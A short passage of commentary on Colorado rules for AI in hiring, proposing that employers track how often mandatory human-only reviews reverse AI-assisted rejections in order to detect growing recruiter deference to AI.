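The Colorado evidence concerns individual decisions, so an employer could defend each one while its recruiters deferred to AI a little more every year. Another part of the rules could help reveal that trend. A rejected candidate can ask for a human review, which the employer must finish within 45 days and in which AI "may not assist". An employer could record how often these reviews reverse the original decision and keep the first year's figure as the start of a fixed baseline. The baseline would be imperfect, because the candidates who ask for a review won't be typical and the reviewer may know the first result.
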